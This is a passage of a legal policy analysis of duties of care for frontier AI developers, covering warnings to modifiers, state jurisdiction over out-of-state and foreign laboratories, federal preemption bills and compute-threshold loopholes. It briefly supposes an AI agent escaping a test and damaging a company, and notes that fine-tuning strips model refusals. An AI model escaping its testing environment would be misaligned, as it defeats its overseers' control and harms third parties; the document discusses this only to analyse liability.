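Tests like these can help a court decide what a reasonable developer would do. One factor listed in SB 1047 was whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. If several leading companies fine-tune their own models adversarially before publishing them, Alder will struggle to explain why it did nothing. The amount of testing should still depend on the model, since a developer has little reason to spend months attacking one that knows almost no chemistry or biology.

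### What the original developer must pass on

Birch can hardly take care over risks that it doesn't know about. The AI LEAD Act would make a developer liable for omitting a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk, and *Liriano* supports a similar duty for modified machines. For a model, the original developer should pass on at least the following:

| Information | How it helps the modifier |
|---|---|
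| Training compute, with its margin of error | The modifier can check whether its changes cross a legal threshold |
| The dangerous abilities tested, with general results | It knows which risks to look for |
| Safeguards that are not part of the weights | It knows that filters on the developer's servers don't come with the download |
| Kinds of change known to weaken the safeguards | It knows that even harmless training data can remove refusals |
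| Tests to repeat after a change | It can compare its version with the original |
| Serious problems discovered after release | It can correct or withdraw its version |

A developer that publishes weights can put most of this in a document beside the download, along with an address for reporting problems and a list that modifiers can join to receive warnings. It should not publish detailed methods for removing safeguards or the exact questions in a weapons test, because criminals would read them too. It could give the sensitive tests to modifiers whose identity it has checked, or let an outside laboratory run them.

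Birch should then pass the same kind of information to Cedar, along with the name of the base model, a description of Birch's changes and the results of Birch's tests. Otherwise Cedar might read Alder's original safety document and assume it still describes the model Cedar is using.

In the nerve-agent story, Alder could have warned Birch in one sentence that fine-tuning on chemistry data may remove the refusals, and that Birch should therefore repeat Alder's tests before release. Birch might then have run the tests and fixed the problem. If Birch had ignored the warning, a court would have found it easier to conclude that Birch was careless and to decide how much of the blame it deserved.

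A warning would not have satisfied Alder's whole duty, though, because someone who removes the refusals deliberately will ignore it. Alder still has to consider that person when deciding whether to publish the weights.

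## Reaching developers in other states and countries

Alder, Birch and Cedar might be in three different states, or Alder might be in another country. To enforce a duty of care against Alder, a state needs a statute that covers it, constitutional authority to apply that statute, a court with power over Alder, and a way to collect the judgment.

### What the statutes claim to cover

The amended RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315 similarly covers developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

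Any one of these links is enough. If Alder trains a model in Texas and one of its engineers works from Brooklyn, Alder has arguably developed the model partly in New York. If a data centre in Illinois runs the model only for customers in Canada, the model is operating partly in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's act more narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in the state. That reading would exclude the Brooklyn example, which the act's word "developed" seems to include.

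California's SB 53 has no such clause. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, but for California this is an inference, because the statute doesn't say so. California courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly meant them to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime law to visiting employees for the days they worked in California, but would not apply its unfair competition law to their overtime in other states. A Texas developer could similarly accept that SB 53 covers a release to Californians but deny that it covers the model's internal use in Texas. This question matters less because several leading developers are headquartered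 in California.

The federal bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) borrows the language of Congress's constitutional power over commerce. A frontier developer must operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", and a foundation model must be available or in use in that commerce. This wording easily covers sales across state lines. Whether it covers conduct abroad is less clear, because the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce does not show that Congress meant a law to apply overseas. A French company selling access to Americans is probably covered, since the sale happens partly in the United States. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly covering developers outside the country who make a model available to people inside it.

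### Whether a state may regulate training elsewhere

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly targets protectionist laws, such as those that burden only out-of-state companies, and none of the three frontier laws is protectionist.

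The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so the law mainly affected farms elsewhere. Producers argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere. It distinguished California's law from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

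The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state instead of at its existing plant across the California border. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The pork producers lost on this point too, but the justices were divided. Three thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against animal welfare, and four would have let the producers try to prove their case. Most justices still accepted that *Pike* has some role, so an AI developer could challenge a state law under it.

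A developer like Alder could argue against a state duty that, although a farmer can keep separate pigs for California, it cannot afford to train a separate model for Illinois. If Illinois controls how Alder tests and secures its one model, it also controls the model that people in Texas use. Fifty states could do the same and contradict each other. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, which it says would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules.

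The reply is that Illinois regulates a product offered to its own residents, and Alder can decline to offer it there. Declining would be expensive. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. But the pork producers also faced a costly choice, and they lost their case. Illinois would also have a better justification than California had, because careful testing makes the model itself safer for residents, while a larger pen does not change the pork they eat.

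The reply is convincing for duties that apply on release. It is much weaker for a duty that applies before training, or to a model that Alder uses only in Texas, because in those cases nobody has offered Illinois residents anything. A drafter can reduce this problem with a clause that forbids a developer from making a covered model available in the state unless it took reasonable care in training, testing and securing the model.

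Even that wording carries some risk in Illinois. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down Indiana rules on how out-of-state makers of vaping liquid built their factories and hired their security firms. Indiana had made following those rules a condition of selling there, much as California later did with its pork rules. *Ross* has probably weakened the decision, but Illinois lawmakers should still tie each requirement to the safety of the model that residents use.

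A general duty of care should do fairly well under *Pike*. Reasonable care means much the same thing in New York as in Illinois, so a developer is unlikely to face contradictory orders. Detailed rules conflict more easily, but current frontier AI laws mostly don't conflict. A developer that reports every incident within Illinois's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Latham & Watkins expect compliance programmes built for California and New York to need only modest changes to meet most of the Illinois act, apart from its audits.

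### Which courts can hear the case

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. A company can face any claim in the states where it is "at home", usually those where it is incorporated and headquartered. A court in another state can hear a claim only if the company deliberately did business there and the claim arises from or relates to that business.

*Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned a woman who died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had designed, built and first sold the car in other states, and a later resale brought it to Montana. Ford argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the crash. The Supreme Court held that Montana courts could hear the case anyway, because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model there.

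*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) applied similar principles to an online business. A Californian bought clothes on his phone from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian payment company. He alleged that Shopify had secretly installed tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile of him. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that he could sue there, even though Shopify treated Californians like everyone else. Courts in New York and Illinois don't have to follow that decision.

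A state's courts cannot always hear a claim against an out-of-state defendant who injures a resident. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a worker injured by a metal-cutting machine could not sue its English manufacturer in New Jersey. The manufacturer sold its machines through an American distributor, and at most four reached the state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court held that injuring a resident does not by itself connect a defendant to the resident's state.

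These limits matter for unreleased models. Suppose Alder has no customers in Illinois, and an AI agent escapes from one of its tests in Texas and damages a company in Chicago. An Illinois court might well lack jurisdiction, and the case would then have to go to Alder's home state. California's action over the Hugging Face breach is a home-state case. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco, where the company is headquartered, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law.

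A legislature can also ask developers to consent to jurisdiction in the state's courts. The Supreme Court held in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) that Pennsylvania could require companies to accept its courts' jurisdiction when they registered to do business there. New York and Illinois already require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements. A duty-of-care statute could require each developer to name an agent in the state and accept jurisdiction for claims under the act. One of the five justices in the majority suggested that Pennsylvania's rule might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, so limiting consent to those claims would be safer than copying the rule.

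### Collecting the judgment

American states must generally enforce one another's civil judgments, including damages that compensate victims, but they need not enforce penalties. In 2011 Nevada's highest court refused to help the city of Oakland, California, collect a judgment against a billboard company because the money was a fine for breaking local rules. Illinois's SB 315 relies entirely on civil penalties, capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer will usually have money in Illinois or want to keep its customers there, so the exception for penalties may seldom matter.

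Penalties are harder to collect abroad. Courts in most countries won't enforce another country's penalties, and the United States has no general treaty in force for enforcing civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments, but a state attorney general could hardly rely on them to collect a penalty from a leading Chinese AI company. In practice, the state would have to find the company's assets in the United States, such as bank balances or money that American customers owe it.

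### Three defendants

The table applies these rules to three developers, assuming that each has a model above the compute threshold and that Illinois has enacted a duty of care with its present territorial wording.

| Question | Laboratory in Texas selling online | Foreign company with US customers | Foreign laboratory that only posts weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statute apply? | Yes | Yes | Probably, once someone runs the model in Illinois |
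| May Illinois apply it? | Yes for release, less clearly for training | The same, with a possible foreign-policy objection | Doubtful |
| Can an Illinois court hear the case? | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Can the state collect? | Usually | Only from assets within reach | Almost never |

The Texas laboratory is the easiest case. Suppose Alder sells subscriptions throughout the country, and a subscriber in Ohio uses the model to disable a hospital in Chicago. Alder's position is close to Ford's because it sells the same service in Illinois and the injury happened there, though it could argue that its sale in Ohio had nothing to do with Illinois.

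The foreign company is in much the same position if it has paying customers in the state, but it has one extra defence against state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring insurers to disclose old European policies that might have belonged to Holocaust victims, because it interfered with the President's diplomacy. A Chinese developer, or the Justice Department, might argue that a state duty interferes with American negotiations over AI, but a court would probably need evidence of a specific conflict to accept that argument.

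A federal duty would work better against this company. For claims under federal law, a federal procedural rule lets a court count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts could hear the case. Congress can probably go further, since the Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) that the Constitution limits the jurisdiction of federal courts less strictly than that of state courts. The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on its market, unless the model is open-source and lacks systemic risk. A federal statute could require both a representative and insurance, so that victims had someone to sue and could collect damages.

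### The foreign laboratory that only posts weights

The third laboratory has no American office, customers or revenue. It uploads its model weights to a public website, where anyone can download them. Many such models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the American laws would not cover them wherever their developers were.

If the model is above the threshold, the territorial wording may cover it. A copy running in Chicago is operating in Illinois, even if its developer has never heard of the person running it. But the laboratory could argue that it has had less contact with the state than the manufacturer in *Nicastro*, which at least sold its machines to an American distributor. *Briskin* does not help much against that argument, because Shopify was dealing with the customer's phone and earning money from the sale. Congress has a better chance of reaching the laboratory, because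 a federal court could count downloads across the whole country. Even then, a judgment would be worth little if the laboratory kept all its money in China.

A legislature could instead place a duty on someone the state can reach. New York has not done this. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only host, use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the amended RAISE Act. If the state cannot reach the original developer, there may be no one who owes the act's duties for that model.

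The website that hosts the weights could require a safety report before listing any very large model, and remove a model after a credible warning. Determined people could still find the file elsewhere. The host would rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. Whether model weights count as such material seems unsettled. A state cannot override section 230, but Congress could write an exception.

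A cloud provider rents out the computers that run the model. It knows who its customers are and can close their accounts, but it often can't see what they are doing and usually shouldn't look. It would be reasonable to require providers to check the identity of customers who run covered models and to act on specific reports of misuse, but not to require them to prevent every harmful use.

The best candidate for the duty of care is a company that sells a product built on the foreign model. It chose the model, earns money from it, and can test the finished product and monitor its users. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on weights from Moonshot AI.

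Product liability law already works this way in places. In Illinois, a shop can usually leave a product liability case once it identifies the manufacturer, but the court can bring the shop back in if the manufacturer is beyond its jurisdiction or can't pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes importers liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. An AI statute could adapt the idea:

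> If the original developer of a covered model has not appointed an agent in the United States, any company that sells access to the model or to a product built on it owes the duty of care for what it sells.

This company should not be responsible for how the laboratory trained the model, because it could not have influenced the training. It would have to test for dangerous abilities, restore missing safeguards and watch for misuse. The rule would make foreign open-weight models more expensive to use, and some American startups rely on them because they are cheap. A foreign laboratory that wanted American companies to use its models could remove that burden by appointing an agent.

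The rule does not stop a criminal from downloading the weights from a foreign website and running them on private hardware. No seller or cloud provider is involved, and the original developer is beyond the law's reach, so the remaining protections are diplomacy with the developer's government and better defences against the criminal's attacks.

### Challenges to the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the January memo creating it listed possible grounds for challenges, including unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations. The task force cannot cancel a law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that its creation does not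 by itself displace any state law, and that airlines and car emissions have national rules because Congress passed statutes.

The most relevant case so far concerned a different kind of AI duty. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of systems used in areas such as hiring and health care to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The company argued that the act regulated conduct outside Colorado because it applied to any system that affected even one resident, and that the act failed the *Pike* test. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, but its complaint relied on equal protection.

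No court decided these claims. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relied on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Courts have therefore not yet tested how *Ross* applies to an AI duty of care.

Neither the task force nor any company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had called the California and New York laws possible "prime targets". The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, which may partly explain the lack of lawsuits. Some of the companies best placed to sue also supported the legislation. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to its signing. Companies might be less supportive of a duty of care with large damages.

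The administration has also tried to stop state laws before they pass. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill with the same 10^26 threshold, and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to displace state law.

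### How federal bills would displace state duties

Congress does have that power. The table estimates what three proposals would do to different kinds of state law.

| Proposal | State disclosure and audit laws | State duty of care for frontier developers | Ordinary negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Those regulating development blocked for three years | Blocked for development, preserved from deployment onward | Preserved |
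| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked | Possibly preserved | Preserved |
| Trahan's revised outline, November 2026 | Preserved if more protective | Probably preserved | Preserved |

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the June draft as displacing state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate what happens at or after deployment. A state duty to take care when releasing a model would therefore survive, but a duty to secure the weights during training would not.

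Section 9(b) of the July bill covers only risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, not a duty of reasonable care. Illinois could argue that it may require developers to be careful even if it may not require them to publish a framework. A developer would answer that the state was regulating the same risk under another name, and that the savings clause for "generally applicable" laws does not protect a duty that binds only frontier developers. The text favours Illinois, though a state that attached audit or reporting requirements to its duty would probably lose those requirements.

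The bill also bars states from imposing "new" obligations, which could mean new since the federal act passed. On that reading, SB 53 would survive because California enacted it in 2025. But the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53 among the clause's targets, so the sponsors intended the clause to cover it. Deleting "new" and adding "or enforce" would make that clear. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue for the federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

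Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum, but someone would have to decide when a state law is more protective. Suppose a state gave developers longer to report an incident than the federal act does, but also required them to take reasonable care. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Comparing individual provisions is easier, and would preserve the state's duty of care while replacing its reporting deadline with the federal one.

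Senator Blackburn's draft contains federal duties of care and would preempt some state AI laws, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Preemption is easier to defend when the federal law includes duties of care than when it replaces a state duty of care with disclosure rules alone. Any of these bills will need support from both parties in the Senate, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majority at 56 to 44.

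State officials disagree about how much authority to give up to Washington. In November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope and that states govern uses of AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286, similarly favored federal oversight of catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Under that division, a frontier duty of care would be federal. But Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, and 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September for a law that maintains states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect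 Americans*, 2026).

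## Testing a draft scope clause

A drafter can find many of a scope clause's faults by applying it to hypothetical developers before the legislature votes. The table applies the scope clauses of SB 1047, the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, SB 53, the EU rules and the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The figures beside each developer are the compute it used itself, the cost of that compute, its yearly revenue and its yearly AI spending.

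The costs again assume $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. Revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years, and each developer has enough business in each place for the law to apply. A question mark means the result depends on a disputed reading.

| Developer | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 | EU rules | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 5 × 10^26; $690 million; $8 billion; $12 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties | Top group |
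| Laboratory without revenue: 2 × 10^26; $280 million; none; $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties? | Basic duties | None before an EU release | Basic duties |
| Foreign open-weight laboratory: 4 × 10^25; $56 million; $300 million; $600 million | None | None | None | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| Retrainer, doubling another company's 6 × 10^25: 6 × 10^25; $83 million; $900 million; $400 million | Full duties or none? | None | Full duties or none? | Systemic-risk duties | Middle group or none? |
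| Distiller: 4.3 × 10^24; $6 million; $20 million; $40 million | None | None | None | Ordinary duties | None |
| University consortium: 1.2 × 10^26; $170 million; $250 million in grants; $200 million | Full duties or none? | Full duties or none? | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties or none? | Basic duties |
| Small fine-tuner of a 3 × 10^26 model: 2 × 10^21; $3,000; $2 million; $500,000 | None | None | None? | None | Basic duties or none? |

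### Where the laws disagree

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no revenue test, so their full duties would have applied to the laboratory without revenue. The RAISE result has a question mark because most of the act's duties began before a developer "deployed" its model. The New York State Senate's text defined deploying as using a frontier model or offering it to others, except for training, development and evaluation. A laboratory that used its model for drug research would have deployed it under that definition, although Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, says the act did not specify any requirements for internal use.

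The clause's wording suggests that a laboratory deploys its model when it uses the model to write code for a successor. The laboratory could call this development, but the exception for development mentions only "the frontier model", while the one for evaluation adds "or other frontier models".

Only the EU rules cover the foreign laboratory, and it could probably avoid them by adding a sentence to its licence that excludes the EU market, even though people in Europe can still download the weights. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an upstream developer stays responsible unless it explicitly excludes the EU market, in which case a company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider instead.

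The retrainer's duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act depend on whether the first company's compute counts as the retrainer's own. If it does, the retrainer's revenue and spending put it in a group with heavy duties; otherwise it has no duties. A drafter should rewrite any phrase that can make this much difference, even if courts would probably choose the sensible reading.

The EU result is clearer. Commission officials judge case by case whether a change is significant, but generally presume it is if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that has doubled a model's training compute would struggle to rebut that presumption. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes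 that the original provider may also have to comply.

A drafter should test the legal text rather than a summary of it. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a third of 10^23 and a third of 10^25 operations as the thresholds for modifiers, but those figures apply only when the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute. Otherwise, the threshold is a third of that compute. A company that added 10^25 operations to the retrainer's base model would therefore be a provider under the summary's figures but not under the legal text.

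New York's clause on distilled models does not apply to the distiller because the distiller has spent too little to count as a large developer. Someone who checked only the definition of the model would have missed this.

None of the five measures clearly covers the small fine-tuner, even though the modified model has lost its safeguards. That is tolerable only if someone else has a duty to anticipate the change. SB 1047 required the original developer to take care over modified copies, though with the drafting gap for cheap fine-tunes. The original RAISE Act required large developers to describe how they would test whether modifying a model could increase the risk of critical harm. A drafter who exempts small fine-tuners should include at least one of these duties.

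### University exemptions

The original RAISE Act's exemption for academic research applied only to accredited colleges and universities. It would probably not protect a consortium set up as a separate nonprofit company, because the company itself would not be accredited. It would also stop protecting a university that licensed its model to a drug company.

SB 1047 had no such exemption, but its definition of "person", in the text archived by AGORA, listed various organisations and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". New York copied this definition. A court could infer that the whole list was limited to nongovernmental bodies. SB 1047 would then have covered a private university but not a public one with an identical model.

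Gluck notes that SB 53 has no exemption for universities, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions don't contain one either. The consortium in the table has only basic duties under SB 53 because no member controls it and its grants are below $500 million. A single university with a teaching hospital could pass that threshold on patient revenue alone and have the same duties as a leading AI company.

The EU AI Act excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. If the consortium publishes its weights for anyone to use, it will struggle to argue that research is still the sole purpose.

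The best argument for exempting universities is that their research on large models is useful and they have no product sales to pay for audits. But stolen weights are just as dangerous if they come from a university, and a company could fund a university to train a model that it planned to license later. A narrower exemption would excuse universities from audits and fees but keep the duty of care and the duty to secure the weights. The exemption should end when anyone outside the research project receives the model.

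### Four technical loopholes

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to get more capability without crossing a compute threshold.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of a model below the threshold | None, but the law may not count it | Count it above 15% of the original compute |
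| Using a trained model as a teacher | Up to about tenfold | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover any student of a covered teacher |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 for caution |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Add the equivalent amount of training compute |

The 15% figure is meant to be the smallest amount of further training that measurably improves a model's general ability. In the experiments they rely on, a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, and results vary by about 1% through chance. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore look for a 2% improvement, which takes

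0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They round this up to 15%, counting several rounds of fine-tuning together. They don't want to count all fine-tuning because it is so common. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

Their rule would count the retrainer's work but not the small fine-tuner's, which added less than a thousandth of 1%. They acknowledge research in which extra training of only 0.1% to 1% drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks. The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, then add 14% to reach 1.13 × 10^26, and the extra training would not count. For a developer's own models, adding up all the training operations, as SB 53 does, works better.

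The second technique includes more than ordinary distillation. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a student trained with help from several trained teachers needed only about a tenth as many steps to match a system trained from scratch, and it went on to beat that system's final performance by 42%. A definition like New York's, which required "similar or equivalent capabilities", might miss a student that surpasses its teacher.

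A developer can enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parameters and then training the result. In one comparison, enlarged models matched ordinary ones while using about half the compute. If that held at the frontier, a model that would normally take 1.6 × 10^26 operations might need only 8 × 10^25. But much of the evidence comes from small, older models such as BERT and GPT-2, and Pistillo and Villalobos say the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure these savings.

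For the fourth technique, they would convert the extra compute used to run a model into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that a model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations uses about 10^11 operations per request. If its developer used 10^14 per request instead, they would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 operations to train. They accept that running a model this way may be too expensive to be worthwhile, and that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models trained with more than 10^23 operations.

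Giving each technique its own threshold would make a statute hard to apply, especially to a developer that combined several techniques or invented a new one. An agency with the power to designate individual models could cover all of these cases, as long as it learned that the models existed.

### Splitting the work

Two companies could plan the retrainer's case in advance. One would stop training at 6 × 10^25 operations and sell the model to the other, which would finish training it. SB 1047's wording on people "acting in concert", which New York copied, offered some protection against this, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act omit that wording. American securities law similarly treats investors who act together as one shareholder for its 5% disclosure threshold.

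Even with those words, a regulator has to prove that the companies coordinated. Counting all the compute in the finished model avoids this problem, if the duty falls on the company that takes the total past the threshold.

A revenue test can also encourage a developer to leave sales to a separate company. Suppose a developer licenses its model exclusively to an independent reseller, which collects $5 billion from customers and pays the developer a $400 million royalty. The developer is below California's $500 million threshold unless the two companies are affiliates. A statute could prevent this by counting what anyone earns from selling access to the developer's models.

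### Selling a model after training

Under SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a company that buys a finished model and does no training of its own is not the developer, even if it holds the only copy. The seller remains the developer but may have closed down, so a bankrupt laboratory's weights could end up with a buyer that has none of the statutory duties.

Who bears the duties and liabilities after a sale also depends on how the buyer structures the deal. If it buys the laboratory's shares, the laboratory continues to exist and keeps its duties. If it buys only the assets, American law usually leaves the old liabilities with the seller, with exceptions for fraud and for a buyer that merely continues the seller's business.

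Under the original RAISE Act, the buyer of a model became the large developer if the seller transferred its full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell, and kept none of them. The rule did not require the buyer to have any staff or money, so a seller could pass its future duties to a shell company. A seller that kept any licence, however small, remained the developer, and the buyer had no duties under the rule, even if it controlled the model.

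The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The statement does not have to name the buyer, so an official would learn that something had changed but not who now held the weights.

Under SB 53, selling a model normally counts as deploying it, because the seller makes it available to a third party, so the seller must publish a transparency report. However, the text archived by AGORA makes an exception when the primary purpose of making the model available is to develop or evaluate it. If the buyer says it plans more training, the seller can argue that no report is due. The buyer can then add a small amount of training, release the model, and argue that its own training used too little computing power to make it a frontier developer.

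A duty of care could deal with sales like this:

> A person who acquires a covered model from its developer or a later owner owes the duty of care for that model from the date of acquisition. The seller remains responsible for the care it took in training the model and in deciding to sell it. Before the transfer, the seller must give the buyer the model's safety records and tell the agency who the buyer is.

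The clause should exclude people who merely download weights the developer has offered to the public, since the rules on modifiers and product sellers cover them.

### How firms behave near a threshold

France offers some of the best evidence on whether companies change their behaviour to avoid size thresholds. At 50 employees, a French firm has to set up a works council and follow stricter rules on mass redundancies, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees. It estimated the cost of the rules by comparing the actual distribution of firm sizes with a model of the distribution without them.

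The rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to society was 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fully adjust and 1.3% if they could. Gourio and Roys examined the same threshold with a different model and found that removing the rules would raise output per worker by less than 0.3%. Firms clearly respond to the threshold, but the estimated economic loss depends heavily on the model.

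Some firms may also have underreported their headcount rather than stayed small. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later found that the cluster of firms at 49 employees was large in tax returns, where firms state their own headcount, but much smaller in payroll records. Compute thresholds could have the same problem, because they also rely on figures from the developer. If an American law accepted the EU's 30% margin of error, a developer that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations could report 9.5 × 10^25.

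American banks respond to thresholds too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on banks with assets above $10 billion, and further rules on those above $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, measured how far banks clustered below the thresholds and calculated how much the rules must have cost to make staying below them worthwhile. The costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Legislators should therefore be somewhat sceptical when AI developers estimate what an audit will cost them.

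There are too few frontier developers for a similar study, but the formula behind the 15% rule gives a rough idea of which ones would be tempted to stay below the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stop just below 10^26 and have a prediction error only about 3% higher. One planning 5 × 10^26 would have an error about 27% higher, which is probably too much to accept to avoid paperwork. Avoidance is therefore most likely among developers planning runs just above the threshold. Adding duties in stages would give them less reason to stay below it.

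### Questions to ask about a draft

| Question | Answer that reveals a fault |
|---|---|
| Can a developer tell before training whether the clause will cover it? | Only after testing the model or learning a rival's figures |
| Can an outsider check the developer's answer? | No, and the developer need not keep records |
| Does the text say whether to count reinforcement learning, abandoned runs and another company's training? | It leaves any of these out |
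| If a model meets its definition, does someone also meet the definition of its developer? | Not always |
| Does a laboratory with no revenue owe the duty of care? | Not until it starts selling |
| Is every modified copy either a new model or a version of the old one? | Some copies are neither, or both |
| Does a $100 fine-tune make a student a developer? | Yes, or possibly |
| If a small fine-tuner has no duties, who must anticipate its changes? | Nobody |
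| Can an agency bring in a dangerous model below the threshold? | No, or a dollar test still excludes it |
| If a threshold falls during training, which duties apply? | Some that the developer can no longer perform |
| Does the duty continue while people are still using the model? | It ends when the company's revenue or spending falls |
| Who owes the duty after a sale? | Only a seller that may no longer exist |
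| When does a research exemption end? | Never, or the text doesn't say |
| If the developer is beyond the courts' reach, who owes care for products built on its model? | Nobody |
| What happens if a developer uses 1% more compute? | It goes from no duties to all of them |
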